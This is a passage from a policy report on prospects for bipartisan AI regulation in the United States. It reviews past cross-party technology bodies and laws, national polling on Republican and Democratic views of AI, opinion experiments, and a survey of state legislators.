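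The permit caused a bitter quarrel with the joint committee. The committee's chairman, the New Mexico Democrat Clinton Anderson, was already feuding with Strauss, so party conflict and personal dislike probably helped bring a technical warning to public attention. The expert panel received a new legal footing in 1957, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS History*. The episode is some of the best evidence in the case for checking by opponents, and it happened when cross-party harmony had broken down.

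The committee and the commission got on well again after Strauss left in 1958, and they worked so closely that Hosmer complained of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which of them decided what. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had within the committee. In the early 1970s some committee members began to share the public's worries about reactor safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation and research to separate agencies. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and activists in both parties accused it of listening only to the nuclear lobby. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

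The charge is fair as it applies to the committee's outlook. Its members believed in nuclear power, and the Congressional Research Service counts this shared sense of mission among the sources of the committee's strength. Its monopoly made the problem worse, because no other committee could see enough secret information to offer a rival bill on atomic energy. Power Magazine contrasts the joint committee with the House committee that writes tax bills, whose power other committees temper because they share authority over parts of tax policy. The joint committee also never had to work while different parties controlled the House and the Senate, so its record is no evidence of how a similar body, such as the joint AI committee proposed in 2026, would cope with divided control.

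### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress next tried an office that could only advise. By the 1960s many members felt they were judging technical programmes on the word of the officials who wanted to run them. Representative Chuck Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". That year, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* recounts, a Democratic Congress and a Republican president created the Office of Technology Assessment to study the likely benefits and harms of new technologies for Congress.

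The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes the office's design. A board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber, set the office's policies and appointed its director, who sat on the board without a vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The office dedicated its last report, *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), to this board. A separate council of ten members of the public and the heads of two other congressional agencies could review the office's work when the board asked.

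For each study, the staff gathered evidence with the help of contractors and panels of outside experts and interest groups. Peer reviewers then checked the draft. The finished report usually set out several policy options, as Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* notes, and left the choice to Congress, so a member who disliked one option could still use the analysis. In just over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995.

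It is harder to establish how much Congress used the assessments. The Congressional Research Service says they helped shape debate and laws on defence, energy, the environment and health, but its evidence is mostly what supporters and critics said about them. In The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, Vary Coates wrote that a report only occasionally had an identifiable impact. A useful report might well leave no trace, for instance if it persuaded a committee to drop a bad idea. Full studies could also take 18 months or more, and the Republican Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that they often appeared well after Congress had made its decision.

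Accusations of bias centred on the office's sceptical study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but argued that one division had put discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the study's accuracy. The director then asked three analysts to review it. They advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered all three unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later gave the opposite account, saying the office criticised the plan because it could see that the technology would not work as claimed.

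Heritage made a good point about procedure, though neither side's complaint settles who was right about the missiles. It was especially concerned about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Equal seats on the board give Republicans little protection if controversial studies can bypass it. Requests also came mostly from committee chairs, who belong to the majority party, and a committee's senior minority member had to submit requests through the chair. Democrats controlled the House from the office's founding until 1995, so Republicans had less influence over what the office studied, despite their equal seats on the board.

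Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government. Ron Packard, a California Republican who oversaw Congress's own budget in the House, said that the Office of Technology Assessment had "done a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that critics had made much the same objections before the office existed. Some Republicans tried to save the office's functions. Amo Houghton of New York proposed moving them to the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million, and Henry Hyde of Illinois supported the plan. It did not become law, and Congress ended the office's funding in 1995.

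Closing the Office of Technology Assessment saved the federal government very little, and the Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the savings largely symbolic. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, suggests that neutrality made the office vulnerable, because an agency that only supplied information was easy to describe as duplicating other research services. No faction needed the office to win, and few voters or donors lose money when Congress stops receiving peer-reviewed reports.

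Later events weakened the argument that the Office of Technology Assessment duplicated other agencies' work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, did not take on a pilot assessment until 2002. It had produced 16 assessments by 2019, when it created a larger unit for the work. Congress never repealed the law that established the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office's closure would not appear in a count of repealed laws, and Congress could reopen it by funding it. The House tried to do so in 2019 with $6 million, but the final budget included no money for the office.

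### Net neutrality

The fight over net neutrality shows what can happen when the parties take turns setting a rule. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block lawful content or discriminate between websites and services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the rules. It has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

Everything turned on a legal classification. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that federal law has two categories, and the FCC can impose net neutrality only on the first:

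- a *telecommunications service*, such as traditional telephony, which must serve all customers on fair terms and faces heavy regulation
- an *information service*, which faces very little

The law did not say clearly whether internet access was a telecommunications service or an information service. The Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, let the FCC adopt either reading and later switch. In 2015 the FCC's Democratic majority classified internet access as a telecommunications service and adopted net neutrality rules. In 2017 a Republican majority reclassified it as an information service and removed the rules. In 2024 a Democratic majority returned to the 2015 classification and restored them. Each vote was three to two. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld both the 2015 order and the 2017 repeal.

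Two months after the third vote, the Supreme Court abandoned the Chevron doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Ohio, decided for itself that internet access is an information service and struck down the 2024 rules. The judges wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations". A future commission cannot easily restart the cycle, because it would need clearer authority from Congress.

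Three commissioners can change an agency's rule, while the filibuster would have protected even a party-line statute, so this case does not prove that party-line rules don't last. Bipartisanship did not prevent the problem either. The two categories come from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which passed with large majorities from both parties. Its drafters could hardly have foreseen how people would use the internet in 2015, and they left the regulator with ambiguous definitions that could support opposite policies and that the parties later fought over.

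Congress had chances to settle the matter. Several bills in 2019 and 2020 would have written basic net neutrality rules into law while denying the FCC the power to regulate internet access as it does telephone service. Others, including one in 2022, would have given it that power, but none of the bills passed. The first group looks like a workable compromise for anyone who cared mainly about blocking and discrimination, but supporters of stronger regulation wanted more. In *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), EPIC, a privacy group that supported the 2024 order, regretted losing a possible route to stop internet providers from selling customers' locations without consent.

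The side that lost at the federal level could also turn to the states. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and Washington and New York adopted rules too. According to Perkins Coie, a law firm, the California and Washington laws still influence how providers behave nationwide. Federal appeals courts have said that the FCC cannot override such laws if it lacks authority over the subject itself. Weak federal authority therefore gave states more room to regulate. A federal AI law with a preemption clause would leave them less room, even if the law itself were weak.

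How much consumers gained or lost is unclear. Each set of federal rules was in force only briefly or not at all, state laws overlapped with them, and providers knew that the rules might return. That possibility could have made providers behave better than the law required at the time, which would hide the effect of repeal.

### FOSTA

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, faced none of these difficulties. The House passed it by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, and it became law on April 11, 2018. It made it a federal crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that their conduct contributed to sex trafficking. FOSTA also narrowed Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects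 websites from most liability for what their users post.

Supporters were responding to a real problem. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review that FOSTA required, cites an anti-trafficking group's figures on federal sex-trafficking cases active in 2019. In 84% of the cases where the method of finding buyers was known, defendants had mainly used the internet. The biggest marketplace was the website Backpage. Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican who cosponsored the Senate bill, said it was disgraceful that existing law had protected Backpage from liability, according to The New Republic.

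Federal prosecutors did not need FOSTA to act against Backpage. As Reason (2021) points out, federal authorities had seized the site and charged people connected with it before the law took effect (the seizure came five days earlier). The law's supporters had a better argument about civil suits, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 2016 that Section 230 barred a claim by trafficking victims against the site.

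The GAO found that prosecutors had hardly used the new offence. Between 2014 and 2020 the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled platforms for commercial sex, mostly under older laws on racketeering and money laundering. By March 2021 it had brought only one case for an aggravated violation of FOSTA, against the owner of the website CityXGuide. An earlier case included the basic offence, according to a footnote in the GAO's report, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count before it reached the jury. No court had awarded victims compensation under the new offence. One person had sued for damages under it, and a court had dismissed the case.

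Justice Department officials replied that the law was new, that it could not apply to conduct before April 2018, and that prosecutors had done well with the older statutes. The first two reasons would weaken with time, but the third suggests that Congress had created a crime that prosecutors did not much need. A stronger defence is that a law can deter people without anyone being prosecuted, and many platforms shut down or left the United States in 2018. The GAO also examined only the new offence, so its count excluded suits under older trafficking laws that FOSTA allowed and Section 230 might otherwise have blocked.

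The GAO could not tell how much FOSTA had changed the market because the seizure of Backpage happened in the same week. Together, the two events scattered buyers and sellers across many smaller sites, and operators moved their servers abroad, mostly to Europe. This made investigations harder, because Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, whereas getting evidence from another country can take months or years. In a 2019 document, the FBI reported that it had become significantly less able to find victims and traffickers since Backpage closed.

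Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reports that sex workers' advocates had warned the law would inadvertently hurt people who sold sex by choice and chill free speech online. Its supporters expected it to give police better tools against traffickers. The advocates' first warning is plausible, since someone who loses a familiar website may also lose a way to vet clients before meeting them. But the GAO's report doesn't vindicate that warning, despite Roll Call's headline, because the GAO studied prosecutions and compensation, not violence or income. Comparing sex workers' safety before and after April 2018 also can't separate the law's effect from that of losing Backpage, because the two events came so close together.

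Congress had heard some of these objections. Above the Law's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230, New GAO Report Points Out* (2021) quotes a Senate speech predicting that the bill would be ineffective, have harmful consequences and drive criminals beyond the reach of the police. The prediction about enforcement was largely right, although the speaker expected traffickers to hide on the dark web, and most advertisements have stayed on publicly accessible sites. The bill received 97 votes in favour, so its sponsors did not need to answer critics.

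### Scoring the cases

The scores in this table are judgements. For the two institutions, effectiveness means how well they did the work that Congress created them for.

| Test | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Office of Technology Assessment | Net neutrality rules | FOSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Strong: Congress passed most of its bills with little change | Strong: both parties helped to create it | Weak: the FCC adopted rules, but Congress never passed a law | Strong: nearly unanimous |
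| Durability | Strong: 31 years and several changes of majority | Mixed: 23 years, then closed by a new majority | Weak: reversed in 2017 and struck down in 2025 | Strong so far: outlasted changes of president in 2021 and 2025 |
| Effectiveness | Mixed: rapid development, poor separation of safety from promotion | Mixed: respected reports, often late | Unclear: the rules changed too often | Weak on prosecutions, unclear on trafficking |
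| Accuracy | Mixed: expert members who shared an optimistic outlook | Fairly strong: outside review, with a dispute over missile defence | Unclear: the dispute was mainly about law and values | Weak on criminal law, better on civil suits |
| Acceptance | High in Congress, low among critics by the 1970s | Mixed: many Republicans suspected bias | Low: each side reopened the question | High in Congress, low among sex workers' advocates |

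The three cross-party cases did well on enactment and unevenly on everything else, but we cannot infer a success rate from them. They are not a random sample of technology laws. Historians and auditors write about committees that became notorious and laws that disappointed people, and may never write about a modest technical law that both parties supported and that worked. Another near-unanimous law, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, could turn out quite differently. Even a random sample of three bipartisan measures would be too small to estimate the rate well. If one of the three succeeded, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 91%.

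The comparison with net neutrality is also weak, because net neutrality is the only party-line case and concerns an agency's rules rather than a statute or an institution. Cases like these are more useful for seeing how cross-party work succeeds or fails. But the explanations come from people who already know the outcomes, so those explanations need to be tested on other cases.

Expert advice helped only when the experts could publish it or somebody had to respond to it. The reactor panel in 1956 had the right expertise, but its warning failed because the commission that received it also wanted the reactor. The Office of Technology Assessment was better placed because it published most of its work and did not run the programmes it studied. For FOSTA, Congress could have asked prosecutors which cases they had been unable to bring under existing law, and written the new offence to cover those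 cases.

Democrats and Republicans on the Joint Committee disagreed about public and private ownership, but both assumed that the country needed reactors quickly, and that assumption mattered most for safety. Having members from both parties did not guarantee that anyone would challenge it. An AI committee could have the same weakness if its members argued about preemption but all assumed that the United States must build more capable systems as fast as possible. The remedy would be to include someone of any party who rejects that assumption, and to give them access to the same confidential information as the other members and the right to publish a minority report.

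FOSTA did best on later review. Without the clause that required the GAO to investigate, Congress might have kept assuming that prosecutors were using the new offence. But the clause required only details of civil suits and compensation, not an assessment of whether fewer people were being trafficked. For that, somebody would have had to choose a measure of trafficking and start collecting data well before April 2018.

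## Surveys of what Republicans and Democrats think about AI

In most national polls, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats want more regulation of AI. How much these majorities mean depends on who answered and exactly what the pollsters asked, including whether they mentioned the drawbacks of regulation.

### Where majorities of both parties agree

*Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports one of the more careful surveys, because people read arguments from both sides before they answered. The survey of 1,202 adults, conducted between July 30 and August 7, 2025, found that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured making certain AI programs pass a test before release. The proposal covered programs that make important decisions about people, such as those on loans, jobs or medical insurance,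 rather than frontier models as such.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* presented respondents with five arguments for testing AI programs, alternating with five against. The first argument for testing compared AI with new drugs, which the government already tests. The reply was that most of these programs only do tasks that humans used to do, often better, and that too much caution would hold back innovation. Each argument for testing convinced 77% to 84% of respondents, but each argument against also convinced 59% to 69%. Republicans found every opposing argument more convincing than Democrats did, but they favoured testing just as often as Democrats did.

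83% of respondents found the first argument in favour convincing and 60% found the reply convincing, so at least 43% found both convincing. Either many people see merit on both sides, or they agree easily with whatever they are reading.

Other proposals in the same survey had about as much support, with 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats backing government audits of these programs. The survey also found that 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported an international ban on weapons that use AI to fire on their own.

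Polls without briefings also find majorities in both parties, though usually with a larger gap:

- The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* covers 1,330 citizens, surveyed from February 17 to March 20, 2026. They could answer that the government had done too little to regulate AI, too much, or about the right amount.
- For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults in March and asked whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not".
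- Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, describes a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May. They had to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation.
- YouGov (2026) asked at the end of May whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace.
- Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October by a progressive polling project, reports how many people want more regulation.

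| Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% | 5 |
| Balara (Fox News) | Protect the public interest first | 77% | 83% | 6 |
| Navigator Research | More regulation | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little | 53% | 77% | 24 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Government is not doing enough | 59% | 88% | 29 |

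Republicans and Democrats have similar views on the speed of AI development and on priorities, and they differ most on whether the government is doing enough. Republicans who want strict rules may hesitate to say a Republican administration has failed to provide them.

### The effect of who governs

Confidence in the government to regulate AI depends heavily on which party is in charge. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with February 2026. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The national share rose only from 62% to 67%, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), so it does not show that Democrats have replaced Republicans as the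 more skeptical party.

General concern about AI has moved in a similar way. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. The figure for Republicans had fallen nine points since 2023, while the figure for Democrats had risen five points since 2023 and 20 since 2021, so the similar figures may reflect opposite trends crossing rather than a consensus. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" narrows the gap, to 89% and 78%. The two polls asked different questions, so they do not prove that the parties have moved apart since Pew's survey.

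In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 43% of Republican local officials and 75% of Democratic ones supported regulating AI. A year later, 68% and 84% did, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. The newer polls cover the general public, so they don't show whether this trend among officials continued. They do suggest that most Republicans still supported regulation after the change of president, since 61% wanted more of it in Navigator's October poll.

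Opinion on the pace of AI barely changed between February and October 2026, even though AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during that time. In February, 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October the figure was 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

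### Samples, sponsors and missing costs

The Program for Public Consultation used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys online. Pew and Quinnipiac start from random samples of addresses or telephone numbers, which give nearly every adult a chance of selection. Pollsters can weight an opt-in sample to match the population in age, education and party, but they cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as comfort with technology, which may be unusually high among people who volunteer for online surveys. Some respondents also answer without reading the questions. If these respondents tend to click "favour", they raise measured support in both parties and make the parties look more alike than they are.

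The survey's stated margin of three points covers only the chance error expected from a random sample of that size. Even with a random sample, the margin for the difference between the parties would be nearly five points if each had about 500 respondents. The Republicans' three-point lead on testing is therefore very little evidence of a real difference. The finding that most people in both parties favour testing is much more reliable, since polls with random samples also find majorities for regulation.

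Selection can also affect which questions a survey asks. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that, nationally, majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies across 14 subjects, including AI. The organisers chose these questions because they had attracted support from both parties in earlier surveys. The project is a good check on whether known agreements hold in competitive states and districts, but the figure of 106 doesn't measure how often the parties agree.

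Advocacy groups have more obvious reasons to choose their wording. In a December 2025 poll on preemption, the progressive group Demand Progress (2025) asked Democrats what their leaders should do about a bill "primarily being proposed by Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress". A Democrat who had never heard of preemption could answer from Trump's name alone. On the right, the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* compared how voters reacted to strongly worded statements by Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley and the AI investor Marc Andreessen. Those reactions can help a campaign choose its slogans, but they are a poor guide to what people would think of a bill.

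The answers a survey offers can affect its results as much as the wording of the question. In the 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation, 83% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats favoured banning political campaigns from using deepfakes in their advertisements. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered a choice between banning AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, requiring disclosure, and not regulating them. Only 32% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats chose the ban. Quinnipiac's question was broader, because not every AI-generated image is a deepfake, but many people also seem to prefer a milder rule when offered one.

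Most of these questions make it easy to support more government action on AI because they don't mention what people might have to give up. When pollsters do mention a tradeoff, it is usually that China might take the lead, and the results depend on the wording. Fox News found in December 2025 that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might allow a country like China to become the world leader. Only 43% thought limited regulation was riskier, while 33% chose strict rules and 23% were unsure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation riskier (48% vs. 42%).

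That party pattern is not stable either. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and Trump's voters in particular prioritised keeping the lead. A politician who opposes an AI bill is likely to talk about China, so polls that mention China are probably a better guide to how support would hold up in a real debate.

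### Signs of division

Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about the companies that build AI. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of well-known American brands, was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. Gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Pew Research Center found a similar change when it asked about confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence. In 2026, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats did.

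Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of only 1 point. It had quarrelled with the Trump administration over surveillance and autonomous weapons early in the year. The small gap is consistent with the idea that Republicans have warmed to AI companies because Trump embraced the industry, since a company he attacked should have gained less. But one company is weak evidence, and Anthropic may differ from the others in ways unrelated to Trump.

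The parties also disagree about who will gain and lose economically from AI. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality, jobs and the like. They sorted respondents using latent class analysis, which groups people by patterns in their answers instead of by age or party. For instance, if people who expect AI to replace workers also tend to expect it to harm consumers, the method will put them in the same group.

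*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a survey in which Borwein and colleagues found four groups with different beliefs about how AI will affect workers and consumers. Some people expect AI to assist workers and benefit consumers, and they favour policies such as retraining. A significant share see it as a threat to both, and they prefer policies that delay job losses. These beliefs already line up with party divisions, so Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit them. However, the survey measured beliefs at only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether people took them from their party or formed them in some other way. Experience of AI at work could still change these beliefs.

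A Quinnipiac University poll found that most Democrats (78%) and most Republicans (61%) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A bill to count job losses from AI could therefore appeal to voters in both parties, though they might then disagree about whether to slow the losses or help people adapt.

Republicans and Democrats disagree more sharply about international cooperation. In the Fox News poll described by Balara, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This is hard to reconcile with the 75% of Republicans who favoured a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2025. Republicans may dislike coordination in general but accept it for a particular danger, or the arguments they read in the 2025 survey may have changed their answers.

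Some aims for AI also have broader support than others. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans what developers should aim for when they adjust the output of AI systems. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries. Reducing bias and portraying a better society had less, and in the United States political ideology mattered more for portraying a better society. A bill on dangerous AI failures would probably start with wider support than one on fairness.

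Neither party has yet made AI its own issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters in a mid-September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans more on AI by 42% to 40%, a difference within the margin of error. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29%, with the rest seeing no difference or having no opinion. Opinion may have shifted in those two weeks, but results would also differ like this if many voters had no firm view.

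Republicans and Democrats divide much more when a question names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than he has, so people were judging the two politicians as well as AI policy. Among Democrats, 73% thought she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey, but it is far larger than the 24-point gap on whether the government has done too little.

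### How opinion on a new technology splits

Few people have the time to study AI policy, so many will take cues from their party. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a strict welfare programme. Without party labels, liberal students preferred the generous version and conservative students the strict one. When Cohen told them which party's legislators supported the programme, they largely followed their own party, even when its position contradicted their usual views. They also denied that the label had influenced them.

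Party cues are not always the main influence on people's opinions. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) found that when people had real information about a policy, it affected their attitudes at least as much as the cues did. But people rarely have such information. Experiments by Macy and colleagues suggest that cues may also be somewhat arbitrary on a new subject.

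However, people can divide without any cue from a party. For *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Some randomly chosen participants first read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks. Among those who didn't, cultural outlook made no significant difference to whether they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who did, people who valued individual enterprise and respect for authority saw mostly benefits, while people who valued equality and collective responsibility saw mostly risks.

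Kahan and colleagues argue that this happens because people fit new facts to attitudes they already have. People who trust business notice the promised products, while those who think it creates inequality and danger notice the hazards. If people respond to information about AI the same way, public education alone could widen the divide. But participants in that experiment read a few sentences by themselves, while people in deliberative polls can question experts and one another.

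Climate change is the best-known scientific issue on which the American parties started close together and then moved apart. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 campaign to act against the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate treaty, which the Senate approved. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters thought that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. The scientific evidence grew stronger over the same period, so the parties can't have divided because the facts became less clear.

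The political conflict changed when international negotiations turned a general worry into proposals that would make energy more expensive. Industries and campaign groups organised against the proposals, and party leaders took opposite sides. Agreement that the problem existed broke down once people were fighting over who should pay to solve it. AI may now be at the stage before such a fight, since concern is widely shared but few federal rules have cost anyone money.

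Party leaders still send mixed signals on AI, unlike on climate change. Rothschild describes Trump's approach as "all-gas, no-brakes", other Republicans as more nuanced, and Democrats as having no unified plan. This could change quickly in 2027 if the new Democratic majority passes a large AI bill with few Republican votes and Trump vetoes it. That would give voters a clear cue about which side their party is on. A joint bill would avoid sending that cue, which is a reason to cooperate even if the other party contributes nothing to the text.

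### Experiments on opinion about AI

The largest relevant experiment found less polarization than the nanotechnology study would suggest. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, written as if by a politician, or to read none. The table gives the change in the share who wanted politicians to intervene, compared with people who read nothing:

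| Statement | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Optimistic: higher productivity and new jobs | −2.6 |
| Balanced: an uncertain future with gains and losses | +4.0 |
| Pessimistic: worse conditions and fewer jobs | +6.7 |

People who already viewed these technologies positively reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and people who viewed them negatively reacted more to the optimistic one. The statements also reduced support for the more extreme of three petitions that participants could sign. Battiston and colleagues therefore conclude that political messages about AI reduced polarization. But the politicians were fictitious and had no party, so participants could not reject a message because it came from the other party.

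One-sided information can move opinion on regulation too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave some of their 2,142 American participants a positive account of AI's environmental effects, and support for regulation fell. An expensive advertising campaign might change opinion more than a short text did, although it would have to compete with opposing advertisements.

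There is much less direct evidence on party labels. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) presents the design of an experiment that randomly varies the content and source of a message about AI, which separates the effect of an argument from the effect of who makes it. Wang (2026) registered the design of another trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, in August 2026. Participants reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity, or neither, then divide $100 among four organisations and answer questions about AI policy.

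Wang's trial does not link policies to parties. Its registry entry, last updated in September, lists no results. With a planned 600 to 800 participants, the trial could reliably detect a difference in response between economic and cultural groups only if it were about half a standard deviation or larger, so it could easily miss a modest effect.

Researchers could test party cues directly by describing the same AI bill to four groups. They would tell the first group that Trump supports the bill, the second that Democratic leaders do, the third that both do, and the fourth nothing about who supports it. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether a joint endorsement makes people accept the bill more readily. Telling half of the third group which changes each party had won would show whether knowing that both parties shaped the bill increases acceptance further.

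### Public agreement and good policy

Majority support in both parties makes it safer for a legislator to vote for a bill, but polls seldom measure how much people care. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition about automation and AI, but only about 3% signed when given a link. A senator who expects a well-funded company to fight a testing rule may reasonably discount a 79% majority if few of those supporters would change their vote over the issue.

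Polls provide almost no evidence about whether a rule would work. When participants in the same experiment were given three descriptions of how language models operate, only 24% of the group that read no statement correctly chose "prediction techniques", fewer than would be expected from random guessing. People don't need to know this to say which risks they would accept. But their support for testing doesn't show that any test would catch a biased hiring program, or that such a test would be worth its cost.

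Popular proposals also leave out details on which people disagree. The final question on testing in the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey allowed either the government or an independent third party to run the tests. In October 2026, Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee the technology, 28% of voters chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Some people who favour testing may therefore disagree strongly about who should run the tests, which a bill has to specify.

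Surveys are more informative about acceptance, especially if they measure how strongly opponents object. In the 2025 survey, people also rated the testing proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Although 20% opposed it, only 15% rated it below 5, so at least a quarter of its opponents found it tolerable. The proportion was about the same among Republicans, with 16% opposed and 12% rating it below 5. This is a good sign for a testing rule, but the proposal people rated had no party's name on it.

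## AI laws in US states and the European Union

State legislators began writing AI rules several years before most of the public had used a chatbot. Their bills show how much agreement on regulating AI remains when legislators have to settle the details.

### How AI bills become partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) combined a survey of state legislators with a close reading of debates in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. About 65% of respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

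| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

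Overall, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so the margin of error for a difference between the parties is roughly 18 points, and the survey could easily have missed a ten-point gap. The gaps on formal regulation, police and weapons are too large to be due to chance. The response rate was about 2%, so legislators already interested in AI may be overrepresented.

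Jacobson and colleagues argue that four features of a debate can trigger party loyalties: how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which policy area the bill falls into.

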